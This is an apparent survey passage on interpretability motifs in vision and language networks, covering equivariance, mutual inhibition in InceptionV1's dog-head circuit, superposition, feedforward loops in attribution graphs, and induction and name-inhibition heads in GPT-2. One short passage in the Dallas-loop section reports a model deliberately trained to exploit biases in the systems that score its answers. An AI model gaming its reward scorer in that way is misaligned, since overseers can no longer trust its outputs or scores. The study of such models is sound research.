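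Other experiments measured equivariance to shifts. Narrower networks scored higher than wider ones, which Bruintjes and colleagues interpret as a sign that equivariance helps a network use limited capacity efficiently. Having more channels to choose from cannot explain this result, since it would favour the wider networks. Training on randomly cropped images also raised the scores. But the equivariance and invariance scores were the same, so the networks did not represent different shifts in separate channels, and a higher equivariance score here does not mean more copies of a feature.

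Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested whole models instead of matching channels. They transform the input by a tiny amount t, undo the transformation at the output, and ask how fast the result changes:

L(f)(x) = d/dt [g₋ₜ · f(gₜ·x)] at t = 0

If f is equivariant, the bracket equals f(x) for every t and the derivative is zero. An image classifier outputs a list of class scores, which has no orientation, so there is no output transformation to undo and the derivative measures invariance. A model's error is the average squared size of L, divided by the number of outputs.

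Gruver and colleagues applied this measure to 410 image classifiers. More accurate models had smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than architectural changes designed to reduce it. In one test, a transformer trained further on rotated digits misclassified 1.14 percent of them, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 percent for six architectures designed to handle rotation.

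They traced much of the remaining error to aliasing, the effect that makes fine stripes on a shirt shimmer on a television screen. When a layer samples its input too coarsely, fine detail appears as a false coarse pattern, which moves by the wrong amount when the image moves. Aliasing explains why a convolutional network is less symmetric than its design suggests, but not why rotated families form.

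Bruintjes and colleagues found more equivariance in convolutional networks than in transformers. This seems to contradict Gruver's result, but the two groups measured different things. The convolutional networks were more equivariant in intermediate layers, but near the output a vision transformer had the highest rotation score of all six models. So a model can give stable answers without containing many rotated copies of a feature. Its answers may also be stable only for familiar images. Gruver and colleagues found larger errors on test images than on training images, and even larger errors on medical images unlike the training images.

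None of these measures has become standard. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) argues that existing ones need ad hoc decisions or suit only certain transformations and kinds of data. Olah's slides also listed how features develop during training as an open question. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) studies this with a measure from information theory. It tracks each layer of several architectures through every training epoch, on tasks ranging from classifying images to colouring them.

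### Symmetry from averaging many networks

Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if data augmentation covers every transformation in the set. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and data augmentation adds transformed copies of each training example. The equivariance holds for any input and at every stage of training, even before training starts.

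The argument is simplest for fully connected networks whose answer should not change under rotation. In the infinite limit, the ensemble's average prediction for an input x is

μ(x) = Θ(x, X) M y

Here Θ(x, X) is a row of numbers that measure how similar x is to each training example, y lists the correct answers, and M is a matrix that depends on the similarities among the training examples and on how long training has lasted. The proof follows the effect of a rotation through this formula:

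1. Rotating two inputs together does not change their similarity. Rotating x therefore has the same effect on the row as rotating all the training examples the other way.
2. The training set already contains every rotation of every example, so rotating it only changes the order of the examples.
3. The matrix M has the same symmetry, so the change of order passes through it and acts on the list of answers.
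4. All rotations of an example have the same correct answer, so the list does not change, and neither does the prediction.

Real ensembles are finite, so Gerken and Kessel tested how closely they approach the limit. One task was to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees does not change this energy. On inputs unlike the training data, individual networks deviated from invariance by 82 percent of a typical energy, while the average of a large ensemble of wide networks deviated by about 0.8 percent. Another test used 16 rotations of each image. On average, ensembles gave 15.24 of them the same label as the unrotated image. A network with built-in symmetry averaged 15.08, falling short of 16 because rotating pixels by angles that aren't multiples of 90 degrees introduces small errors.

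The theorem explains how equivariant behaviour can arise without an equivariant architecture, but only the average over networks is symmetric, whereas InceptionV1's curve detectors are all in one network. The theorem also assumes a limit where the similarities Θ stay fixed throughout training, so it cannot describe how a network comes to represent curves.

### When symmetric behaviour requires symmetric layers

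A result from January 2026 comes closer to the motif. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) asked what must be true of the layers of a single network whose output is exactly equivariant. Their theorem requires the weights to be identifiable, meaning that any other weights that compute the same function differ only by a harmless change inside the network, such as reordering the neurons in a layer.

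If a network f satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is a rotation, then rotating the input, running the network, and undoing the rotation at the output still gives f(x). Absorbing the rotation into the first layer's weights and its reversal into the last layer's gives a new set of weights for the same function. If reordering neurons is the only change to the weights that preserves the function, the new weights must be the old ones with the neurons reordered. Rotating the input therefore reorders the activations in the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. When the image rotates, each neuron's activation must either stay the same or move to another neuron, as approximately happens with the curve detectors.

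Some networks have inactive or redundant neurons, which allow further changes to the weights that leave the function the same. The theorem covers these networks by applying the argument to the smaller network left after removing those neurons.

The permitted changes depend on the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its total input. With tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, a neuron can also change sign if its outgoing weights do. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small tanh networks on photographs and, in the second half of training, penalized them for treating mirror images differently. Most of the 64 first-layer filters became symmetric or antisymmetric, or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. In a network with eight attention heads, units that each weigh parts of the image differently, two heads exchanged roles when the image was mirrored. Because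 the penalty forced the symmetry on the networks as a whole, these experiments show how it spreads through the layers but do not show that ordinary training would produce it.

The theorem does not yet cover InceptionV1 or most transformers. InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero, a rule known as ReLU, and mathematicians have only partial results on when the weights of deep ReLU networks are identifiable. One obstacle is that ReLU satisfies

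ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

so a pair of neurons with opposite weights can pass a signal on unchanged, and a network can use such pairs to be equivariant without reordering its neurons. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, did learn many opposite pairs in the experiments. The theorem also leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and are essential to transformers.

Rotation has a more basic mismatch with the theorem, which starts from a symmetry of the whole network. Training on mostly upright photographs does little to make a classifier treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. Its early layers can still contain rotated curve detectors, as the networks trained on upright digits suggest. Mirrored pairs fit the theorem better, since a mirrored dog is still a dog. Even for reflection, the theorem does not determine which features will come in pairs and which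 will be symmetric on their own.

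## Merging cases and suppressing rivals in vision networks

InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately but has to give both the same label. Both sets of detectors feed a common neuron, a pattern that Olah and colleagues call unioning over cases. The two sets also inhibit each other before they merge. Similar inhibition appears in many other circuits and may be a separate motif.

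### The dog-head circuit

To do well on ImageNet, a classifier has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of InceptionV1's neurons detect parts of dogs. The circuit for dog heads spans four layers:

1. Over three layers, two mirrored pathways run side by side. One contains detectors for heads facing left and the other contains matching detectors for heads facing right.
2. At each step, the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them.
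3. In the last layer, neurons with positive weights from both pathways respond to a dog's head in either pose.

The detectors for a head with a neck also depend on position, responding only if the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pose, so that the snouts converge on the same point.

Training could have produced a much simpler circuit, in which a single neuron adds up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout wherever they appear. That neuron would respond to dogs facing either way, but also to a jumble of dog parts. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate circuit. They add that some parts of the head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes, so the two pathways are not the whole mechanism.

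### A toy version

A toy version shows what the mutual inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let

l = ReLU(L − R)

r = ReLU(R − L)

output = ReLU(l + r)

The last column shows a detector that simply sums the evidence.

| L | R | l | r | Output | L + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
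| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two detectors give the same output unless both views appear at once. In that case, the summing detector gives its strongest response, while the toy circuit gives none. The toy circuit's output is |L − R|, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is XOR ("exclusive or"), a logical operation that is true when exactly one input is true. A real head faces one way, so strong evidence for both directions in the same place probably means the parts don't form a head.

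The circuit comes closer to XOR as the inhibition gets stronger. If each pathway subtracts a fraction k of the other's evidence, a single view gives 1 and both together give 2(1 − k). The circuit is a plain sum at k = 0, an ordinary OR at k = 0.5, where either view or both give 1, and an XOR only at k = 1. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has "some XOR like properties".

The toy model leaves out much of the real network, including the direct routes, the many units in each pathway and the grids of weights. It also doesn't represent position in the image. In the real network, the signals from two dogs facing opposite ways need not cancel out if the dogs are far apart, because each neuron responds to only one patch of the image at a time.

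### Merging edges and boundaries

Unions also occur much earlier in the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families and found what they call an early example of the motif in the second layer. Many first-layer neurons are Gabor filters, which detect an edge at a particular angle and position with the dark side on a particular side. They usually come in pairs with opposite weights. If one member of a pair receives a total input of g, the other receives −g, and a second-layer neuron that adds them computes

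ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|

Second-layer neurons called complex Gabors respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They also combine filters at similar angles, and they resemble the "complex cells" that neuroscientists have found in animals' visual systems.

The formula is the same as in the toy dog circuit, with g in place of L − R. But here the opposite weights already prevent both filters from being active at once, so the pathways don't have to inhibit each other. A union therefore doesn't require cross-inhibition, and a researcher who finds one should not assume the other is present.

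Boundary detectors a few layers later merge cases in a similar way. High-low frequency detectors of both directions strongly excite a neuron for vertical boundaries, so it responds whichever side has the fine detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to this family, and eight of them help to detect boundaries. These eight also use other evidence, such as edges and changes of colour.

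These circuits are easy to overlook because researchers often estimate how a neuron affects another two layers later by multiplying the weights along each route and adding the results. This method ignores the ReLU in between. In the toy dog circuit, L reaches the output through l with weight 1 × 1 and through r with weight −1 × 1. The total is zero, although L alone turns the output fully on. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cancellation in a real boundary detector. Neurons for fine texture excite the high-low frequency detectors on one side and inhibit them on the other, and the two effects cancel when the boundary detector accepts both directions. A researcher has to examine the middle layer, or measure the influence on particular images, to see the union.

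### What negative weights do

In its simplest form, Goh's motif of specialization through negative weights is a neuron that computes ReLU(G − X), where G is a general feature and X is something that would make G the wrong answer. The neuron then detects G without X.

An extreme example of this in InceptionV1 is a neuron that detects black and white. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. According to Olah and colleagues, it roughly computes NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). If its constant were 1 and each colour detector had a weight of −1, the neuron would be active by default and any strong colour would switch it off. The features that excite this neuron therefore explain almost nothing about what it does.

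Most other neurons combine excitation with inhibition, as in these examples from Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance:

| Later neuron detects | Excited by | Inhibited by |
|---|---|---|
| A curve at one angle | Earlier curves at the same angle | Earlier curves facing the opposite way |
| A patch of one hue | Earlier patches of the same hue | Patches of slightly different hues |
| A line | A change of colour across the line | A change of colour along the line |
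| A human beside an animal | A human on the expected side | A human on the animal's side |

In the first two rows, a curve's strongest rival is the one least like it in angle, whereas a hue's rivals are its neighbours. One explanation for both is that inhibition falls on whatever the earlier layer still fails to distinguish. Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which leaves an error for the later layer to remove. With hues, Olah and colleagues report that very different colours inhibit each other in early layers, but that later layers already distinguish them, and inhibition then concentrates on similar colours. If the explanation is right, a researcher could predict where negative weights will be in an unfamiliar family by measuring which of its members respond to each other's inputs. The evidence so far is thin because it comes from hand-picked detectors.

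Inhibition can also carry information about shape. A boundary detector may have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors in places where the object should be continuous, because a boundary there is evidence against the shape.

With all these uses, "inhibition" is too broad to be a motif. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) point out in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* that about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative, so some kind of inhibition will appear in any circuit. The narrower claim that related features suppress one another leads to predictions that could fail.

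Hamblin and colleagues also object to the usual explanation of a feature as a sum of parts, such as a rabbit made of legs, ears and eyes. They argue that excitation and inhibition play different roles because of ReLU. Once a neuron's total input is below zero, more inhibition doesn't change its output, so an image that suppresses the neuron as strongly as possible produces the same output as one that just fails to activate it. Studying the most inhibiting images as counterparts to the most exciting ones is therefore a poor way to learn what the negative weights are for. The researchers tested their account by removing inhibitory connections, which they call "virtual lesioning", and report that the results support a role for inhibition in making responses selective.

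In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) cut AlexNet down to the connections needed for each of 1,000 categories, pruning positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. The resulting circuits needed 6 percent of the network and were 2 percent more accurate than the whole. However, they also changed how they divided the pruning among the layers, so the improvement may not all come from the balance. They describe a "macro-motif" shared by the circuits, in which each keeps about 93 percent of the weights in the first layer and far fewer in later ones, down to about 5 percent in the sixth. The term refers only to how many connections survive in each layer, not to how they are arranged.

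### Lateral inhibition in animals

The suppression between units in InceptionV1 resembles lateral inhibition, which biologists have long known about in animal vision. In the retina, activity in one cell can reduce the activity of its neighbours, which exaggerates the contrast at an edge. In both cases, units with related preferences suppress each other, and those that remain active are more selective.

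In lateral inhibition, though, cells at the same stage of processing inhibit one another. This takes time, because a suppressed cell suppresses its own neighbours less, which changes their activity in turn. InceptionV1's learned weights run only from one layer to the next. An early left-facing detector inhibits a later right-facing one, but the later one cannot inhibit it back. Each round of competition needs another layer, which may be why the dog-head pathways repeat the inhibition at every step.

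InceptionV1 has one form of suppression within a layer, local response normalization, which reduces a neuron's activation when other neurons at the same position are strongly active. The network's designers built this step in, so it isn't a pattern that training discovered, but it does affect the circuits. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that small errors in a widely used reimplementation of this step significantly changed the model's behaviour.

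### Superposition

The third pattern on the 2020 list is superposition, as in the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog neurons. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs, and a small example shows how. Take two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂. One breed of dog produces (1, 0), another produces (0, 1), and a car produces (1, 1). Three neurons in the next layer can recover all three features:

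- first breed: ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
- second breed: ReLU(a₂ − a₁)
- car: ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

Two neurons now store three features, but a photograph with both breeds also produces (1, 1), so the network misclassifies it as a car. Features that share neurons must therefore seldom appear together. The scheme works better in large layers. A layer of n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and features stored along those directions interfere with one another only slightly.

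In a graph whose nodes are features, superposition disappears, but the dog-head circuit still has two pathways leading to one detector. Superposition is therefore better described as a way of storing features than as a wiring pattern. Researchers can still use it, like a motif, to form expectations about new cases, for example that features sharing neurons will rarely occur in the same image.

It is also hard to tell superposition from a union by looking at a neuron's incoming weights. The neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs has several separate groups of inputs, just as the dog-head neuron does. Later layers can use the merged signal from a union as it is, because the direction a dog faces doesn't matter for recognizing it as a dog, but after superposition they have to separate cats from cars again.

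Negative weights are ambiguous for the same reason. The formulas that recover the two breeds are identical to those for l and r in the toy dog circuit, but the subtraction removes interference from a car when recovering the breeds and suppresses a rival view in the toy circuit. Two dog neurons with opposite effects on later dog neurons could be doing either, and a researcher can't tell which without knowing what else those neurons respond to.

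Superposition also hides other motifs when researchers study neurons one at a time. If a neuron that represents five features connects to another that represents five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. Researchers usually look only at the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues warn that the many small ones may also be important.

*The Missing Curve Detectors* used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of two neurons into separate features. One was a second-layer neuron that Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify in 2020. It split into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors, so this unclassified neuron had contained part of an early union. The other was a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had used as one of four examples of boundary detectors.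 It split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, at the same angle. The merging of directions may well still hold after the split, but it would have to be traced again for each feature.

### Testing the dog-head account

Olah and colleagues traced the whole sequence of mirrored pathways, mutual inhibition and a final merge through the dog-head circuit. Their account is convincing because the neurons' meanings fit the weights, including the weights' positions, over several layers. The signs of the weights alone would not make the circuit remarkable. If the four weights between two neurons in one layer and two in the next were each positive or negative at random, one set in 16 would have the same signs as the dog-head circuit, with excitation along each pathway and inhibition between pathways. A layer of 500 neurons contains 124,750 pairs, so there would be a great many accidental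 matches.

Researchers who understand the circuit should also be able to predict what happens when they edit it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues planned to test the dog-head circuit this way in a later article. Olah's slides from the same year report that removing the right-facing detector of a head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is good evidence for separate pathways, since a detector that summed dog parts regardless of direction would have no right-facing unit to remove. It also suggests that the direct routes cannot fully make up for a missing pathway.

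The edit does not test the mutual inhibition, but a researcher could do so by setting only the negative weights between the pathways to zero and showing the network images with evidence for both directions. In the toy circuit with L = 1 and R = 0.3, this would raise the output from 0.7 to 1.3. If the real detector's response hardly changed, the XOR-like behaviour would be an incidental detail of the weights.

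In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found the merge again with better nodes, the features of sparse autoencoders trained on five of the network's middle layers. In one circuit, features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer. That feature then contributes to three more specific ones, for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. The merged feature is therefore broader than dogs, and it is an intermediate step in the circuit.

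Bozoukov found the connections by removing a feature's activation, identifying the activation in the next layer that changed most, and looking for the feature closest to it. This evidence, again from a single example, supports the claim that the network merges the two directions but does not establish that they inhibit each other. Some features in these layers also respond to animals on the left or right side of the image, whichever way they face, so part of what the network merges may be location.

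Vision transformers give a partial check from a different architecture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, annotated about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features in three models and traced the circuit behind one curve detector. Colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and curves and lines into a more complex curve detector, much as in InceptionV1. The match covers only which features build which others. Kim and colleagues average each feature's activity over the whole image, so their circuits cannot show whether a head is on the correct side of a neck, or whether a colour change in the wrong direction inhibits a line detector.

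Kim and colleagues' results support the switch from neurons to features. In the main model, circuits made of features accounted for 94 percent of the model's behaviour on their measure, compared with 61 percent for circuits made of neurons. The model recognized freight cars by their containers and wheels, but also by the graffiti that often appears on them. Kim and colleagues removed misleading features of this kind from seven categories, and the model became better at telling images of the real object from images that contain only the misleading feature. Its score on that test rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 would be perfect), while its ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. The dog-head circuit still needs a test of this kind, in which researchers remove one input to a merged detector and measure the effect over many images.

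## Patterns traced in language models

Lindsey and colleagues traced attribution graphs for many prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, and listed the structures that kept appearing. Some describe the layout of a whole graph. For example, most paths begin at features for particular words, pass through more abstract features, and end at features that promote particular output words. Others are closer to motifs: feedforward loops, circuits that are active by default, and late features that lower the probability of the most likely next word.

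The list is based on experience with the graphs rather than a count. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their method may also favour some patterns, such as the feedforward loop, which needs an edge that bypasses an intermediate step. Features in their substitute network can write directly to every later layer, which makes these long edges much more prominent.

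### The Dallas loop

The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin".

The graph also contains shortcuts, and because all the edges are positive, each shortcut completes a coherent feedforward loop:

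| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Say Austin | The output "Austin" |
| Say a capital | Say Austin | The output "Austin" |
| Dallas | Texas | The output "Austin" |

The same pattern appeared in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the scoring biases promoted the word both directly and through features for baking ingredients, although other pathways contributed more.

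Interventions support the main steps of the Dallas graph. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated this kind of swap in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They automatically grouped features by how they responded to a few test prompts, then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. The answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7 percent for random features from the same layers. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of meaning worked in only 4.2 percent. Success varied by subject, with rates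 of 78 percent for book authors, 42 percent for company founders, and 19 percent for painters' first names. Birardi and Paulo tuned the strength of each swap and chose the best of several combinations of groups, but gave the random features the same advantages.

These experiments show that the intermediate step from city to state affects the answer in two different models. They do not test the loop, which would require cutting the direct and indirect routes separately, then together, and comparing the effects. If either route alone were enough to produce "Austin", the other would be a backup. If both were necessary, the loop would work more like an AND gate.

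### What the loop can do without time

The arabinose loop in *E. coli* does not respond to short signals because Y takes time to accumulate. In a forward pass (the single run through the layers that produces one token), a language model computes Y as soon as its inputs are available.

The gate also differs, because the total input to a node in an attribution graph is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which extends the method to a model that also processes images. When the node is an output word, the contributions of the two routes add up. The Dallas loop is therefore more like the flagella loop, in which the effects of two activators add, than like the arabinose loop. The answer may still depend on both routes, even though neither gates the other, because the word must score higher than the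 other candidate words.

Features inside the network can have a threshold, and then the same wiring can require agreement. Let

Z = ReLU(X + Y − θ)

where θ is the threshold. With inputs of 0 or 1, Z responds as follows:

| X | Y | Z when θ = 0.5 | Z when θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The lower threshold makes Z active when either route is active, and the higher one requires both.

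However, requiring both X and Y to be active has a different effect in a language model than in a cell. In a cell, Y reflects X's earlier activity, so Z responds only if X has stayed active. In a forward pass, both routes start from the same activation of X. If Y has no other input, it adds no information, and the loop only changes the shape of Z's response to X. The requirement becomes useful when Y also has other inputs. For example, if a misleading word can activate Y, Z still needs direct input from X, so Y can't activate it by mistake.

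The incoherent loop can detect a middle range of its input X, a function that does not depend on timing. Let Y = ReLU(X − 1) and Z = ReLU(X − 2Y). Z rises from 0 to 1 as X rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as X rises to 2. Similarly, the target in the galactose loop can be most active at an intermediate signal strength. Functions that depend on steady levels can carry over from cells to a forward pass, but functions that depend on timing can do so only if something takes the place of time.

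Depth is one possible stand-in for time, because layers run in a fixed order. Each of several layers could read X from the residual stream and add a little to Y, and a later layer could erase X before Y had grown large enough. But every layer has its own weights, so training would have to build each addition separately, whereas in a cell the same reaction continues. Looped models are closer to the cell because they run some of their layers more than once. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models, and models that gained layers during training, repeat one copying behaviour across their depth. This shows that a step can recur, but it doesn't show that a quantity builds up from one round to the next.

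Successive tokens are a better substitute. An attention layer can average a feature over earlier positions in the text, which gives Y a memory. Suppose Y is the average of X over the latest four tokens, X was inactive before the first token shown, and Z has the threshold of 1.5:

| Token | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
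| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Z switches on only at the third token and switches off as soon as X does, as the arabinose genes do in response to cAMP. A transformer could therefore perform the loop's best-known function across a text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature is often active at many neighbouring tokens, so a suitable input exists. To show that a real loop works this way, a researcher would have to vary how many tokens in a row activate X and find that Z stays off during short runs. The Dallas loop does not filter this way, since "Dallas" occurs only once in the prompt and still determines the answer.

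### Circuits that are on by default

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologizes and says it has no record of such a person. "Can't answer" features drive this response. They receive positive input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant, so they are on by default. The name activates "unknown name" features, which further strengthen the "can't answer" features.

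When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". In the graph for this prompt, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features resemble the black-and-white detector in InceptionV1, which is active unless a colour detector switches it off.

The default circuit also contains a feedforward loop. Known-entity features inhibit the "can't answer" features directly, and they also inhibit the "unknown name" features, which would otherwise activate the "can't answer" features. Both routes suppress the "can't answer" features, so the loop is coherent. The loop connects groups of features, and individual features within a group may have different connections.

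Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the activity of these groups:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer instead of declining |
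| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually declines to answer |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Still does not decline |

The Karpathy case is the most informative because the researchers used a pattern found in questions about sport to find the cause of an error in a question about research papers. Without intervention, the model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model did not have the right answer.

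The last row of the table counts against the simple account, which predicts that activating the "unknown name" features should be enough to cause a refusal. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Features that lower the likeliest word

Some features in the last layers become active just before a particular word and lower that word's probability. One suppresses "Austin" in the Dallas prompt, while the "say Austin" features promote it. Another lowers the probability of "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse but raises that of the word fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and of why such features are so common and prominent only in late layers.

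If the same evidence activates both the promoting and the opposing features, the wiring is an incoherent feedforward loop. By analogy with the galactose circuit, the loop might keep a word's probability from rising too far as evidence for the word grows. Researchers could test this by strengthening the Texas features in small steps and measuring the opposing feature at each step. If the opposing feature did not respond, something else would have to activate it, and the loop would not exist.

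Attention heads, which select positions in the text and copy information from them, can also suppress likely words. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines a known copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. This kind of head lowers the probability of a word that other heads are about to copy from the text. Features and heads are different kinds of node, but they resemble each other here in their effect on the output.

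### Copying with two heads

The induction pattern is the best-known arrangement of attention heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Kowal" and later the word "Marta" again. Two heads in different layers can predict "Kowal":

1. A previous-token head gives each position information about the token before it. The position of "Kowal" now carries a record that "Marta" came first.
2. At the second "Marta", an induction head looks for a position with that record. It finds "Kowal" and copies it to the output.

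The pattern works even for names that were not in the training data, because it depends on repetition and not on meaning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore measured it by giving a model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. A head scores highly if, at each repeated token, it attends to the token that followed that token's first occurrence.

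Induction heads occur in many models, but their importance varies. Researchers had proposed them as the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Heads of both types often score high on both measures. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring heads of one type while keeping those of the other.

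In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed the learning of tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads harmed it much more. Induction heads mattered more on an older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Some of the earlier disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

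The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences and severely weakened a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In the study of looped and grown models, removing a large share of the induction heads hurt learning from examples more than it did in an ordinary model, although function-vector heads still mattered more for that ability. Researchers who find an induction head can therefore predict what it will copy, but not how much removing it will reduce the model's performance.

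### Inhibiting the wrong name

The sentence "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes this task, called indirect-object identification, as a benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced for GPT-2 small, which gets about 80 percent of such sentences right. Wang's team traced a circuit of attention heads that performs the task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found it again in the larger GPT-2 Medium:

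1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "Tom".
3. Mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now mostly "Anna".

The circuit rules out the repeated name and copies the one that remains, so it doesn't have to identify Anna as the recipient. Like the dog-head pathways in InceptionV1, it inhibits an alternative, but by changing where another head attends. A head's attention weights add up to one, so reducing attention to "Tom" leaves more for the other words.

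GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which attends to the second "Tom" and directly lowers its probability. This head has a larger effect on the answer than any other. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding heads attend to all the names, so the role differs somewhat between the two models.

### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo and colleagues asked whether a circuit found for one task helps explain another. In their second task, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time.

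The circuit for colours also used heads that detect repetition and heads that copy. In place of the inhibition heads, it used three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as guessing among three colours.

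The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one of them, or 78 percent. The name circuit had four other heads and the colour circuit had three. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 would share about two. But this is a very loose null model, like comparing a gene network with random networks that ignore degrees. Circuits for other tasks are a better comparison. Merullo and colleagues mention a circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another, which shared essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

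Their repair experiment is stronger evidence. The inhibition heads were active during the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong. The researchers forced these three heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
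| All four | 93.7% |

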